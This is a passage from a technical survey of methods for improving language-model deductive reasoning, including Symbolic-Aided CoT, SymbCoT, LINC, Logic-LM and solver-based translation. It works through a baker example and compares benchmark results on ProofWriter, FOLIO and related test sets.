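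This kind of check cannot detect a misread premise. If the model copies P5 into its list as "All people on the day rota own bicycles", the wrong answer to Question B follows from the cited lines. Having a program number the original sentences avoids this risk. Natural Program also lets a step use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November, although a deductive task may forbid this. *VeriCoT*, a later method, translates each step into formal logic for a solver to check. It also identifies whether the supporting premises come from the text, common sense or an earlier step.

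### Symbolic-Aided CoT

Natural Program was not tested on the usual deductive test sets, but Nguyen and colleagues tested a more elaborate format, Symbolic-Aided CoT, on four of them. It uses notation that looks like computer code but is not run. The model writes everything as text in a single response, copying the pattern of worked examples in the prompt.

Before the call, a program splits the problem into sentences and tags them Rule1, Rule2 and so on. For Question A, the model would then write something like this:

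```
KB = {}
=> Rule1 = "Mira is a baker"
KB = {Mira is a baker}
=> F(KB("Mira is a baker"), Rule2) => "Mira is an early riser"
KB = {Mira is a baker, Mira is an early riser}
=> F(KB("Mira is an early riser"), Rule3) => "Mira does not work nights"
KB = {Mira is a baker, Mira is an early riser, Mira does not work nights}
=> F(KB("Mira does not work nights"), Rule4) => "Mira is on the day rota"
KB = {Mira is a baker, Mira is an early riser, Mira does not work nights,
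      Mira is on the day rota}
=> Validate("Mira is on the day rota", KB("Mira is on the day rota")) = True
```

KB stands for knowledge base, a running list of facts. It starts empty, and the model first adds the stated facts about the subject of the question. Each F line applies one rule to facts in the list and produces another fact. The model adds that fact unless the list already contains it, which is meant to prevent loops. Finally, the Validate line compares the statement with the list and gives True, False or Uncertain.

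The response above takes about 200 tokens, more than three times the ordinary chain. Most of the extra length comes from rewriting the list after every hop. If the list grows from one fact to nine, one fact at a time, the model writes 45 facts in total.

The table shows accuracy with ordinary CoT and then with Symbolic-Aided CoT. Both prompts included worked examples.

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
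|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8% → 68.7% | 74.0% → 89.0% | 58.0% → 59.3% | 56.9% → 55.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8% → 78.7% | 95.8% → 97.2% | 72.7% → 77.3% | 66.7% → 65.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% → 77.0% | 97.2% → 97.8% | 81.7% → 86.3% | 74.0% → 65.2% |
| GPT-4 | 67.4% → 77.1% | 91.0% → 100% | 73.3% → 86.3% | 67.7% → 74.5% |

The gains on ProofWriter are far too large to be due to chance. On Qwen3 8B, they came mainly from questions whose correct answer is Uncertain but which the model had previously answered True or False. This is surprising because the only two worked examples in the published ProofWriter prompt have the answers False and True.

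The GPT-4 gains are less certain. Nguyen and colleagues took their GPT-4 baseline from *DetermLR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead of running it themselves. *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2024) reports 98.8% for GPT-4 with CoT on PrOntoQA. Against that baseline, the nine-point gain would be about one point.

The notation doesn't prevent bad steps. In one ProofWriter problem, Rule14 was that quiet people are nice. Qwen3 8B applied it to "Erin is nice" and derived "Erin is quiet", which reverses the rule. Tags can be wrong too. A worked example in the PrOntoQA prompt cites Rule17 for "Max is a yumpus" when the correct tag is Rule18.

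Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the notation to see what each contributed. They conclude that the running list helps the model avoid loops, and that the Validate line helps by bringing the model back to the original question before it answers.

### Why the format did worse on FOLIO

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the FOLIO results to outside knowledge, which ordinary chains use and their format discourages. The scores support this only in part. With the format, each of the two 8B models answered only two fewer of the 204 questions correctly. Qwen3 14B answered 18 fewer correctly, a drop of 8.8 points, which is about the most that chance could explain between two separate scores on a set this small. GPT-4 presumably has at least as much world knowledge as the smaller models, so it should have lost at least as much. Instead it gained 6.9 points, or 3.9 if the baseline is the 70.6%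 that Xu and colleagues report.

Accuracy on each label would be a better test. Outside knowledge should help a model on questions whose answer is True or False and mislead it on those whose answer is Uncertain, so a format that excludes it should lower accuracy on the first group and raise it on the second. Nguyen and colleagues break down results by label for ProofWriter, but outside knowledge is of little use there.

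The notation may be part of the problem. Sun and colleagues reproduce a FOLIO question with these premises: no digital media are analog, all streaming services are digital, every printed text is analog, hardcover books are printed texts, and if *1984* is a streaming service then it is a hardcover book. The statement to judge is that *1984* is not a streaming service. It is true, because supposing that *1984* is a streaming service would make it both analog and not analog. But no premise gives an unconditional fact about *1984*, so a running list of facts has nothing to start from, and the likely answer is Uncertain. GPT-4 also got this question wrong with an ordinary chain of thought, but ordinary prose at least allows a supposition.

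### DetermLR: sorting the premises

Other methods spread structured reasoning over several calls. DetermLR, by Sun and colleagues, begins by having the model sort the premises into two groups. A determinate premise is a plain statement about something in the question, such as P1. An indeterminate premise usually has a form such as "if x then y" or "x or y", and becomes useful in combination with others. The method then repeats four steps:

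1. The model picks the determinate premise most relevant to the question and scores the other premises, mainly by the words they share with it.
2. It derives a new fact from that premise and the ones with high enough scores.
3. It checks that the new fact follows, helps with the question and doesn't repeat a premise.
4. A program stores the fact, or the failed attempt, for the next round.

For Question A, the first round would combine P1 and P2, which share the word "baker". As in Selection-Inference, a premise the model passes over is still available in later rounds. But the method depends on wording. The sorting prompt defines a premise as determinate if it shares a noun or adjective with the statement and does not contain "if". P4, "Anyone who does not work nights is on the day rota", meets this definition for Question A even though it is a rule.

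With GPT-4, DetermLR took an average of 8.6 steps on FOLIO questions and 14.6 on ProofWriter questions. Each step takes more than one model call. If a step uses separate prompts to choose premises, derive a fact and check it, a ProofWriter question needs about 44 calls, plus the calls that sort the premises. In a timing test, DetermLR took 62 seconds per question, compared with 143 for Tree of Thoughts.

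Removing the stored history reduced accuracy on ProofWriter the most, from 79.2% to 68.3%, which is almost the same as ordinary CoT. Removing the initial sorting lowered it to 71.5%, and choosing premises at random lowered it to 72.3%.

### SymbCoT: translate, plan, solve, verify

SymbCoT, by Xu and colleagues, translates the premises into first-order logic but has the same model do the reasoning. It calls the model at least four times, first to translate the problem, then to plan the proof, carry out the plan using rules of logic, and check both the translation and the proof. The later calls receive the original text along with the formulas, so details lost in translation are still available.

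Formal notation can make a word such as "some" harder to overlook. P5 becomes

∃x (DayRota(x) ∧ OwnsBicycle(x))

which means that at least one x is on the day rota and owns a bicycle. It leaves open who x is. Xu and colleagues give a similar case from a golf tournament. One person in a six-way tie was from Belgium, and a player called Descampe was on the leaderboard and from Belgium. An ordinary chain concluded that Descampe was in the tie. With SymbCoT, the model noticed that the formula didn't name Descampe, and correctly left the question open.

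The table compares these methods on GPT-4. The first two rows come from Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Model outputs per question | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 1 | 67.4% | 91.0% | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| Vote over 16 chains | 16 | 69.3% | 93.4% | 74.7% | 68.1% |
| Symbolic-Aided CoT | 1 | 77.1% | 100% | 86.3% | 74.5% |
| DetermLR | Dozens | 79.2% | 98.6% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
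| SymbCoT | 4 or more | 82.5% | 99.6% | 93.0% | 83.3% |

Extra tokens alone don't explain the gains from structure, since a vote over 16 ordinary chains added at most 2.4 points. Dozens of calls also brought no clear benefit over one well-structured response, as DetermLR, which makes dozens of calls, scored within about two points of Symbolic-Aided CoT, which uses one response, on every test set. SymbCoT did better than both on three of the four sets, but the table doesn't include a vote over several Symbolic-Aided CoT responses, the obvious comparison using the same number of tokens.

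SymbCoT's advantage also depended on the model. On FOLIO, it raised GPT-4's score by almost 13 points over the CoT baseline that Xu and colleagues report, but GPT-3.5's by only half a point. The verification call added 6.9 points on FOLIO and nothing on ProofWriter, so it may not be worth using when the premises are simple template sentences.

### Logic-of-Thought: adding derived premises to the prompt

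*Logic-of-Thought* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses formal logic to add information to the prompt. The model picks out the sentences that express conditions and turns them into formulas. A short program then derives further formulas using three laws: two negations cancel out, "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and "if p then q" and "if q then r" together imply "if p then r". The model translates the new formulas into English, and the final call includes them with the original problem. The whole process takes about four calls.

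For Mira, the program could link P2, P3 and P4 into "If someone is a baker, they are on the day rota". With that sentence in the prompt, Question A needs one hop instead of three. Question B is riskier, because the method's formulas cannot express "some". If the model writes P5 as "if on the day rota, then owns a bicycle", the program will derive that all bakers own bicycles and add that to the prompt. The original P5 is still there, so the model may detect the conflict, but the prompt now also contains a false premise.

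Liu and colleagues added the method to four others, including CoT and self-consistency, on five test sets and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They count improvements in 37 of the 40 comparisons, but their table shows 35 gains, two ties and three losses. The gains over ordinary CoT were small on deductive tasks. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 70.6% on closed-world ProofWriter questions and from 85.3% to 85.5% on a subset of FOLIO. The 4.35-point gain on ReClor highlighted in the abstract amounts to two questions out of 46.

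Some early gains disappeared in larger tests. In the 2024 version of *Logic-of-Thought*, adding the method to self-consistency raised GPT-4's score by 4.5 points on 200 LogiQA questions. In the final version, which used 1,302 questions, it lowered the score by 1.4 points.

Most of the benefit may come from restating the conditions clearly rather than from the logic program. On RuleTaker, a test set similar to ProofWriter, direct prompting scored 51.9% and the full method 59.4%. When Liu and colleagues left out the program and translated the extracted formulas back into English, the score was still 59.1%, which preserved nearly all of the gain.

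### Strengthening the link between a tag and its rule

In Symbolic-Aided CoT, a tag such as "Rule14" may appear hundreds of tokens after the sentence it refers to. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) keeps the same prompt but changes the model's internal computation to strengthen the link between the tag and its sentence.

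A model's attention mechanism consists of many heads, each with its own weights for earlier tokens. The weights are

A = softmax(S + M)

where S holds the raw scores, M holds adjustments to them, and softmax turns the totals into proportions. Normally M only stops tokens from drawing on later ones. The intervention adds two more adjustments. Between a tag and the words of its own rule, it adds c × median(S) + b, where c and b are settings that control its strength. Between a tag and other rules, it sets M to minus infinity, which reduces the weight to zero. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to between 7% and 20% of the heads, chosen because they mainly store or copy information, and only while the model reads the prompt. The extra computation is negligible.

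The gains were small. Qwen3 32B's score rose from 79.7% to 82.5% on ProofWriter, and OLMo 2 32B's rose from 51.3% to 54.3% on LogicalDeduction. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored the same on ProofWriter and 0.4 points lower on PrOntoQA. All these differences could be due to chance if the two scores are treated as independent, although a paired test might show that some are real. The intervention requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only send text to a commercial model can't use it.

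### The price of a format

Symbolic-Aided CoT needs long worked examples to teach the model its notation. The two in the ProofWriter prompt take roughly 1,200 tokens with their instructions, about twice what ordinary worked examples of the same problems would need. At the invented prices used earlier, they cost $0.0024 per question. With the problem and a 200-token response included, Question A would cost about $0.0046, nearly six times as much as with zero-shot CoT. A provider's discount for repeated input would lower the cost, since the examples are the same for every question.

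The examples must also suit the type of problem. For LogicalDeduction, the running list of facts becomes a row of numbered positions, which the model fills in as it works out the order. Someone with a new kind of problem has to design and test a new notation.

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested a compact version with minimal structure, which was usually less accurate than the full version. On ProofWriter, it scored 5.7 points lower with Qwen3 32B, 9.8 lower with OLMo 2 32B and 10.3 lower with Phi-4. On FOLIO, Qwen3 32B scored one point higher with the compact version, but the other two models did much worse. Much of the notation that looks unnecessary in the full version therefore seems to be useful.

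A strict format can also interfere with reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, a standard notation for labelled data. Stricter requirements generally did more harm, but a fixed format sometimes helped with classification. One cause was that GPT-3.5, in one test, put the answer field before the reasoning field, which removes the benefit of a chain of thought.

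The company .txt, which makes software for enforcing output formats, disputed these results, arguing that the study had used different prompts for structured and free answers. When it reran three of the tasks with matching prompts, structured answers did slightly better. The tasks were school maths, joining letters and tracking objects as people swap them, so neither side tested the usual deductive reasoning datasets.

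The results for Symbolic-Aided CoT don't settle the dispute, because the ordinary CoT baseline also had a fixed template, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. That template may have lowered the baseline's accuracy. On ProofWriter, Qwen3 8B scored 57.8% with the templated CoT and 60.0% when it answered directly. A fairer test would include free-text CoT with only the final label in a fixed format.

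Newer models may gain less from structured premises. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that adding a solver improved on zero-shot CoT by less than 2% with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction. Symbolic-Aided CoT has the model imitate a solver, so it probably wouldn't add much more on those datasets.

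## Translating the problem for a logic solver

SymbCoT has a model translate the premises into first-order logic and then reason over the formulas itself. Alternatively, the model can do only the translation, known as autoformalization, and a solver such as Prover9 or Z3 can work out what follows from the formulas. The solver doesn't skip conditions or make mistakes because of irrelevant premises, and running it uses no tokens. But an error in the translation can still make the answer wrong.

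### The Mira problem in formulas

In these formulas, ∀x means "for every x", ∃x "for at least one x", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", and → "if ... then".

| Premise | Formula |
|---|---|
| P1. Mira is a baker. | Baker(mira) |
| P2. All bakers are early risers. | ∀x (Baker(x) → EarlyRiser(x)) |
| P3. No early riser works nights. | ∀x (EarlyRiser(x) → ¬WorksNights(x)) |
| P4. Anyone who does not work nights is on the day rota. | ∀x (¬WorksNights(x) → DayRota(x)) |
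| P5. Some people on the day rota own bicycles. | ∃x (DayRota(x) ∧ OwnsBicycle(x)) |

Question A becomes DayRota(mira), and Question B becomes OwnsBicycle(mira).

Prover9 tests a statement by assuming it is false and looking for a contradiction. For Question A, it assumes that Mira is not on the day rota. By P4 she works nights, so by P3 she is not an early riser, and by P2 she is not a baker. This contradicts P1, so Mira is on the day rota.

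In a full run, the solver makes two searches, one for a proof of the statement and one for a proof of its negation. The answer is True if the first search succeeds, False if the second does, and Uncertain if neither does. Both searches fail for Question B, so the answer is Uncertain. A True or False answer comes with a proof, but Uncertain may only mean that the solver found no proof in the time allowed. Timeouts are rare on problems of this size. Ni and colleagues counted one among the 4,600 programs that GPT-4o wrote for AR-LSAT.

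Suppose the model omits the "no" in P3 and writes ∀x (EarlyRiser(x) → WorksNights(x)). The solver can then prove that Mira works nights, so P4 no longer applies to her and the answer to Question A becomes Uncertain, which is correct for the formulas the solver received. If the question were whether Mira works nights, the solver would return True with a valid proof, although the original premises imply the opposite. A solver's proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas, not that the formulas mean the same as the sentences.

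A translation can also be too literal. "Anyone" in P4 refers to people, so a model might translate P4 as ∀x ((Person(x) ∧ ¬WorksNights(x)) → DayRota(x)). The premises don't include the fact that Mira is a person, so the solver again returns Uncertain for Question A.

### Logic-LM and LINC

*Logic-LM* matches the solver to the type of problem. Pyke, which applies if-then rules, handles PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, and Prover9 handles FOLIO. A constraint solver, which searches for an arrangement that satisfies every condition, handles LogicalDeduction, and Z3 handles AR-LSAT. The prompt explains the solver's grammar and gives worked examples that pair each formula with the sentence it translates. If the solver reports an error, the model receives the error message and its faulty formulas, then tries again, up to a set number of times. Fixed rules or another model call then turn the solver's output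 into an answer.

Across the five test sets, this improved accuracy by an average of 39.2% over direct prompting and 18.4% over CoT. The GPT-4 results that Ni and colleagues list are more mixed. Logic-LM scored 79.7% on ProofWriter, compared with 68.1% for CoT, but 83.2% on PrOntoQA, compared with 91.0% for CoT. On AR-LSAT it scored 43.0%, but only by using a CoT answer whenever the translation failed. Without that fallback it scored 19.6%, about the same as guessing among five options.

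*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used Prover9 throughout and added a vote. The model translates each problem ten times, Prover9 runs every translation, and a program discards the ones that fail to run and returns the most common answer among the rest. The other methods in the comparison also used a vote over ten samples.

On 360 ProofWriter problems, LINC scored 96.4% with GPT-3.5 and 98.3% with GPT-4, the latter about 26 points higher than CoT with the same model. GPT-3.5 with CoT did no better than chance on problems of two or more hops, while LINC was nearly perfect regardless of the number of hops. On 182 FOLIO questions, the benefit shrank as the model improved. LINC beat the best other method by 14.2 points with StarCoder+, a small open model, and by 7.7 points with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, it scored 72.5% against 75.3% for CoT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

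When the models wrote the formulas and then answered without a solver, they did no better than with direct prompting, so the formulas alone did not produce these gains.

GPT-4 scored similarly on FOLIO with CoT and LINC but made different mistakes. With CoT, it sometimes reversed a rule, or concluded that there was "no evidence" and then answered False. LINC more often returned Uncertain when the correct answer was True or False, but its True and False answers were more reliable. In a typical error of this kind, a premise described what happens when "a person" reads a book, but the formulas left out the fact that Harry, who had read one, was a person.

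*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested LINC on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It used 81 FOLIO problems in which key nouns had been replaced with implausible ones, leaving the logic unchanged. LINC's accuracy changed by less than five points on every model, whereas Llama 3.1 8B with CoT fell from 92.6% to 72.8%. CoT was still more accurate than LINC on the altered problems for all five models. On the usual 204 FOLIO questions, CoT led by 3 to 20 points. Asking the models to reason in writing before each translation raised LINC's scores by 1 to 10 points, which was not enough to match CoT.

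### Execution rate and accuracy

A translation can fail because it doesn't run, or because it runs and gives the wrong answer. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, measure the two separately:

overall accuracy = execution rate × execution accuracy

The execution rate is the share of translations that the solver can run, and execution accuracy is the share of those runnable translations that give the right answer. Multiplying the two gives overall accuracy, which for Logic-LM with GPT-4 on AR-LSAT is 32.6% × 60.0% = 19.6%. This calculation doesn't work for systems that fall back on another method when a translation fails.

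In LINC's experiments, 13% of GPT-4's translations had syntax errors, as did 38% of StarCoder+'s. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways, such as writing Summer(July4) in one formula and Loves(Alex, Summer) in another. The solver detects these errors, but it can't detect when a formula that runs has lost information. One model turned "Nazi German politician" into the single property NaziGermanPolitician, so Prover9 could not show that the man was German.

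Repairing syntax helps programs run but does not necessarily correct errors in translation. When Ni and colleagues allowed GPT-4o up to two repairs on each AR-LSAT program, the execution rate rose from 87.8% to 97.4% and accuracy from 36.1% to 45.7%. When they allowed a third repair, the execution rate was 97.8%, but accuracy fell back to 36.5%. A high execution rate is therefore weak evidence that the translations are right.

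### The choice of formal language

A model can translate the same premises into several formal languages, and may write some better than others. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) compared Pyke's notation with answer set programming (ASP), a rule language often used for planning and scheduling. Overall accuracy differed by up to 53.2 points between set-ups, and execution accuracy by up to 49.3. The set-ups also differed in how much explanation the prompt contained, so the language was not the only cause.

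The later version by Beiser and colleagues added two notations for first-order logic. One comes from NLTK, a Python library for language processing, and the other uses standard logical symbols. Prover9 solves problems written in either. The researchers tried eight prompt styles on seven models, with one worked example, no repairs and no fallback. The table gives results on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter.

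| Formal language | Average, all models | Average, GPT-4o mini | Best result, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyke | 45.8% | 59.8% | 93.8% |
| ASP | 53.9% | 61.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order logic, NLTK notation | 60.4% | 72.7% | 99.8% |
| First-order logic, standard symbols | 65.3% | 72.9% | 100% |

First-order logic scored higher on average than the two rule languages, but the five-point difference between its two notations could be chance. The languages' best results differ much less than their averages, which suggests that a well-chosen prompt can make up for most of the accuracy lost by choosing a poor language.

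The ranking of the notations also changed from model to model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.9% with NLTK notation and 6.8% with ASP, while ASP had the highest average with DeepSeek-R1. Another advantage of first-order logic is that it can express FOLIO's premises. Ordinary rule languages can hardly do so, which is why Beiser and colleagues left Pyke and ASP out of their FOLIO tests.

### Sampling translations and filtering them

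Draft-and-Prune, by Ni and colleagues, adds a filter to LINC's vote. The model drafts a plan in ordinary language, listing the people or objects, their possible values and how each condition will become a formula. It then writes a program from the plan, with up to two repairs. Only the planning stage is randomized, so that the programs reflect different interpretations of the problem without extra syntax errors.

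The filter relies on each AR-LSAT question having exactly one correct option. If no option fits a program's formulas, the formulas are too strict or contradict one another. If several options fit, the formulas are too loose. The method discards both kinds of program and takes a vote over the rest.

Draft-and-Prune scored 78.4% on AR-LSAT with GPT-4, using 20 programs per question. Without the filter that rejects bad translations, it scored 45.1%. On GPT-4o, Draft-and-Prune scored 78.0%, while a LINC-style vote over 20 translations scored 44.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from rejecting bad translations rather than from generating more translations.

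The method is expensive. One GPT-4o program takes about 5,200 input tokens, mostly for the worked examples, and 1,060 output tokens. At the invented prices used earlier, that is $0.02 per program and $0.42 for 20. Five programs scored 64.0% with about 31,000 tokens, while a vote over 15 chains of thought scored 38.5% with about 30,000, so extra tokens don't explain the higher accuracy.

The filter can catch few translation errors on True, False or Uncertain questions. The mistranslated P3, for example, gives exactly one label for Question A, Uncertain, so it would pass. On ProofWriter, the filter left GPT-4's score unchanged at 98.3%. On AR-LSAT with Kimi-K2.5, a newer model, the whole method scored 95.4%, no better than a single chain of thought.

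### Checking one step at a time

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) combines a model's own reasoning with a solver. A single mistranslated premise can spoil a whole-problem translation, so the method, called Hybrid Reasoning, translates small pieces as well. It has three stages:

1. The model writes a proof as a list of steps, each citing the premises or earlier steps that support it, and gives a provisional answer.
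2. Another call translates each step and its cited support into formulas, and Prover9 checks whether the step follows. Steps that fail are dropped.
3. If the provisional answer is True or False, it stands. If it is Uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the statement, and then its negation, from all the premises plus the steps that passed.

Suppose the model derives that Mira is an early riser in Question A, then stops and answers Uncertain. Prover9 accepts the step, and in the third stage it finds the other two hops and changes the answer to True. For Question B it finds no proof either way, so the answer stays Uncertain.

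Canoğlu and Qara tested the method on 182 questions from FOLIO, 225 from ProofWriter, 210 hard ones from ProverQA and 200 from PrOntoQA. In the table, "Translation" means that the whole problem is translated once and Prover9 solves it. CLOVER is a 2025 method that breaks up each sentence before translating it. Both CLOVER and Logic-LM use a CoT answer when translation fails. All figures in the table are percentages.

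| Test set | Model | Direct | CoT | Logic-LM | LINC | CLOVER | Translation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.1 | 88.5 |
| FOLIO | GPT-5 Nano | 79.1 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| FOLIO | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| FOLIO | Grok 4.3 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
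| FOLIO | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 85.2 | 83.5 | 87.4 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 88.5 |
| FOLIO | **Mean** | 80.0 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 88.4 |
| ProofWriter | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.8 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| ProofWriter | GPT-5 Nano | 96.4 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| ProofWriter | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 97.3 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| ProofWriter | Grok 4.3 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 86.2 | 98.2 | 96.9 |
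| ProofWriter | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 92.9 | 93.8 | 85.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 96.9 |
| ProofWriter | **Mean** | 83.2 | 87.0 | 81.6 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| ProverQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.0 | 71.4 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| ProverQA | GPT-5 Nano | 59.0 | 59.0 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 76.2 |
| ProverQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49.0 | 59.0 | 71.9 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 68.1 | 78.1 |
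| ProverQA | Grok 4.3 | 71.9 | 63.8 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 74.8 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 76.2 | 71.9 | 75.7 | 48.6 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| ProverQA | **Mean** | 65.4 | 65.0 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| PrOntoQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | GPT-5 Nano | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
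| PrOntoQA | Grok 4.3 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | **Mean** | 95.2 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

Hybrid Reasoning scores highest with every model on FOLIO and ProverQA. Averaged over the five models, its lead over each other method is statistically significant on both datasets, and is smallest over Logic-LM, at 5.3 points on FOLIO and 4.9 on ProverQA. For individual models, its lead over Logic-LM is significant after correction for multiple tests only with GPT-5 Nano on FOLIO. On ProofWriter, whole-problem translation does just as well with far fewer calls.

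Whole-problem translation was 3.4 points worse than CoT on FOLIO, where people wrote the sentences, but about 10 points better on ProofWriter's template-generated text. Its errors followed the same pattern as LINC's. On FOLIO, 98.8% of its False answers and 90.7% of its True answers were correct, compared with 66.6% of its Uncertain answers.

The models' native reasoning was switched on in all of these tests, including those labelled "direct". DeepSeek and GPT-5 Nano ran at high reasoning effort, Grok at low effort, Qwen with thinking enabled and Gemini at its provider's default setting. This probably explains why asking for a chain of thought added so little on average. It also makes the solver's contribution more impressive, because the models were already reasoning without it.

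*Prove What You Can* reports no token counts. Excluding PrOntoQA, its models proposed an average of 4.4 steps per problem, and each step needs its own translation. Writing the proof takes another call, which brings the average to between five and six, and further calls link the steps to the goal and recheck Uncertain answers. If each of the five to six calls used 1,000 reasoning tokens, those tokens alone would cost about $0.05 at the invented prices, compared with $0.01 for a single call. The comparison doesn't include voting over several chains of thought, so it doesn't show how accurate a method without a solver would be for the same money.

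### Why models stop early

When the correct answer was True or False, the models' provisional answer was Uncertain in 19.7% of cases on FOLIO, 18.7% on ProofWriter and 47.4% on ProverQA. They gave the opposite label in at most 3.1% of cases. The steps they wrote were mostly sound, with Prover9 accepting 93% of them. On ProverQA, proofs that ended in Uncertain averaged 4.9 steps, while those that reached a correct True or False averaged 8.7.

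A ProofWriter problem about whether Bob is green shows how this happens. Grok 4.3 derived that Bob is smart, then answered Uncertain on the grounds that nothing connected Bob with being green. Under one premise, people who are kind and big are not green, but applying it required first deriving, in three more steps, that Bob is furry, big and kind. The model had looked only for a link between the goal and the facts it already had. P4 would look just as irrelevant to someone who knew only that Mira is an early riser.

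Early stops increased with depth, from 2% of one-hop ProofWriter problems to about 25% of five-hop problems. Gemini and Grok accounted for most of them. Neither was set to high reasoning effort, so they may have stopped early partly because they reasoned too briefly.

The third stage changed 378 Uncertain answers to True or False. Of these changes, 326 were correct, 19 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 33 replaced one wrong answer with another.

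Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 came from formulas that contradicted one another. Prover9 can prove anything from contradictory premises, and the method tries to prove the statement before its negation, so the answer in these cases is always True. The contradictions often arose because the model translated "either ... or" as allowing both options when the premise meant only one. Another 28 changes also came from contradictory formulas and were correct only because the right answer happened to be True.

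A program could check for contradictions before accepting a proof. On ProverQA, this would raise the share of correct changes from 78.4% to 96.4%, but it would lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points because it would also remove answers that were correct by luck. The loss is worth accepting if someone will rely on the proofs.

A simpler version of the method provides much of the benefit with less computation. When Canoğlu and Qara left the checked steps out of the third stage and gave Prover9 only the original premises, mean accuracy was 86.9% on FOLIO, 97.4% on ProofWriter and 77.0% on ProverQA. The full method scored 1.5 points more on FOLIO and 1.8 more on ProverQA, but 0.6 less on ProofWriter. The simpler version doesn't translate individual steps, and it calls the solver only when the model answers Uncertain.

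Unstated facts were still an obstacle in 2026. One ProverQA problem had a rule that applied to "any snake", but no premise that Forest, the animal in question, was a snake. The model stopped early, and the solver could not finish the proof either.

### Checking the translation itself

A solver can't compare a formula with a sentence, so the translation needs a separate check. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English for this. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, a program turns each one into a formula, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them. The translation passes if one matches, and fails if the program has tried every reading it can handle and none matches. Otherwise, the program gives no verdict.

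Checking against several readings matters because a sentence can have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book, or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one.

Clark and Katz used the check on translations by three small open models. They let a solver answer a question only if every premise and the question had passed. All of its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions and 56.7% of the PrOntoQA questions. When the solver used the first translation that ran, without any check, it answered 76.5% of the ProofWriter questions correctly, but about one in seven of its answers was wrong.

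Asking a language model to judge the translations worked much less well. Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas, and put one deliberate error in half of the formulas. The best of three small models accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but caught only 49.9% of the faulty ones. Larger models may be better judges, but the experiment didn't include any.

The grammar check needs separate settings for each type of text, and Clark and Katz did not test it on FOLIO, where translation is hardest. It can also accept an unintended reading. In five cases it accepted a formula meaning "no A is P" for a sentence of the form "some A is not P", because the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence.

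## Asking the model to revise its own answer

In iterative refinement, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and writes a new one, sometimes for several rounds. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) calls this intrinsic self-correction when all the criticism comes from the model itself, without a solver, a person or an answer key. In most experiments, the method has added little or lowered accuracy, even though it ought to suit deduction, where checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. This is largely because models often fail to recognise their own errors.

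### Self-Refine and Reflexion, call by call

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model with three prompts:

1. The first call contains the question, and the model writes an answer.
2. The second call contains the question and the answer, and the model writes feedback. Worked examples in the prompt show feedback that picks out a particular phrase and suggests a change.
3. If the feedback meets a stopping condition, such as a high enough score, a program returns the current answer.
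4. Otherwise, the next call contains the question and all the earlier answers and feedback. The model writes a new answer, and the program returns to step 2.

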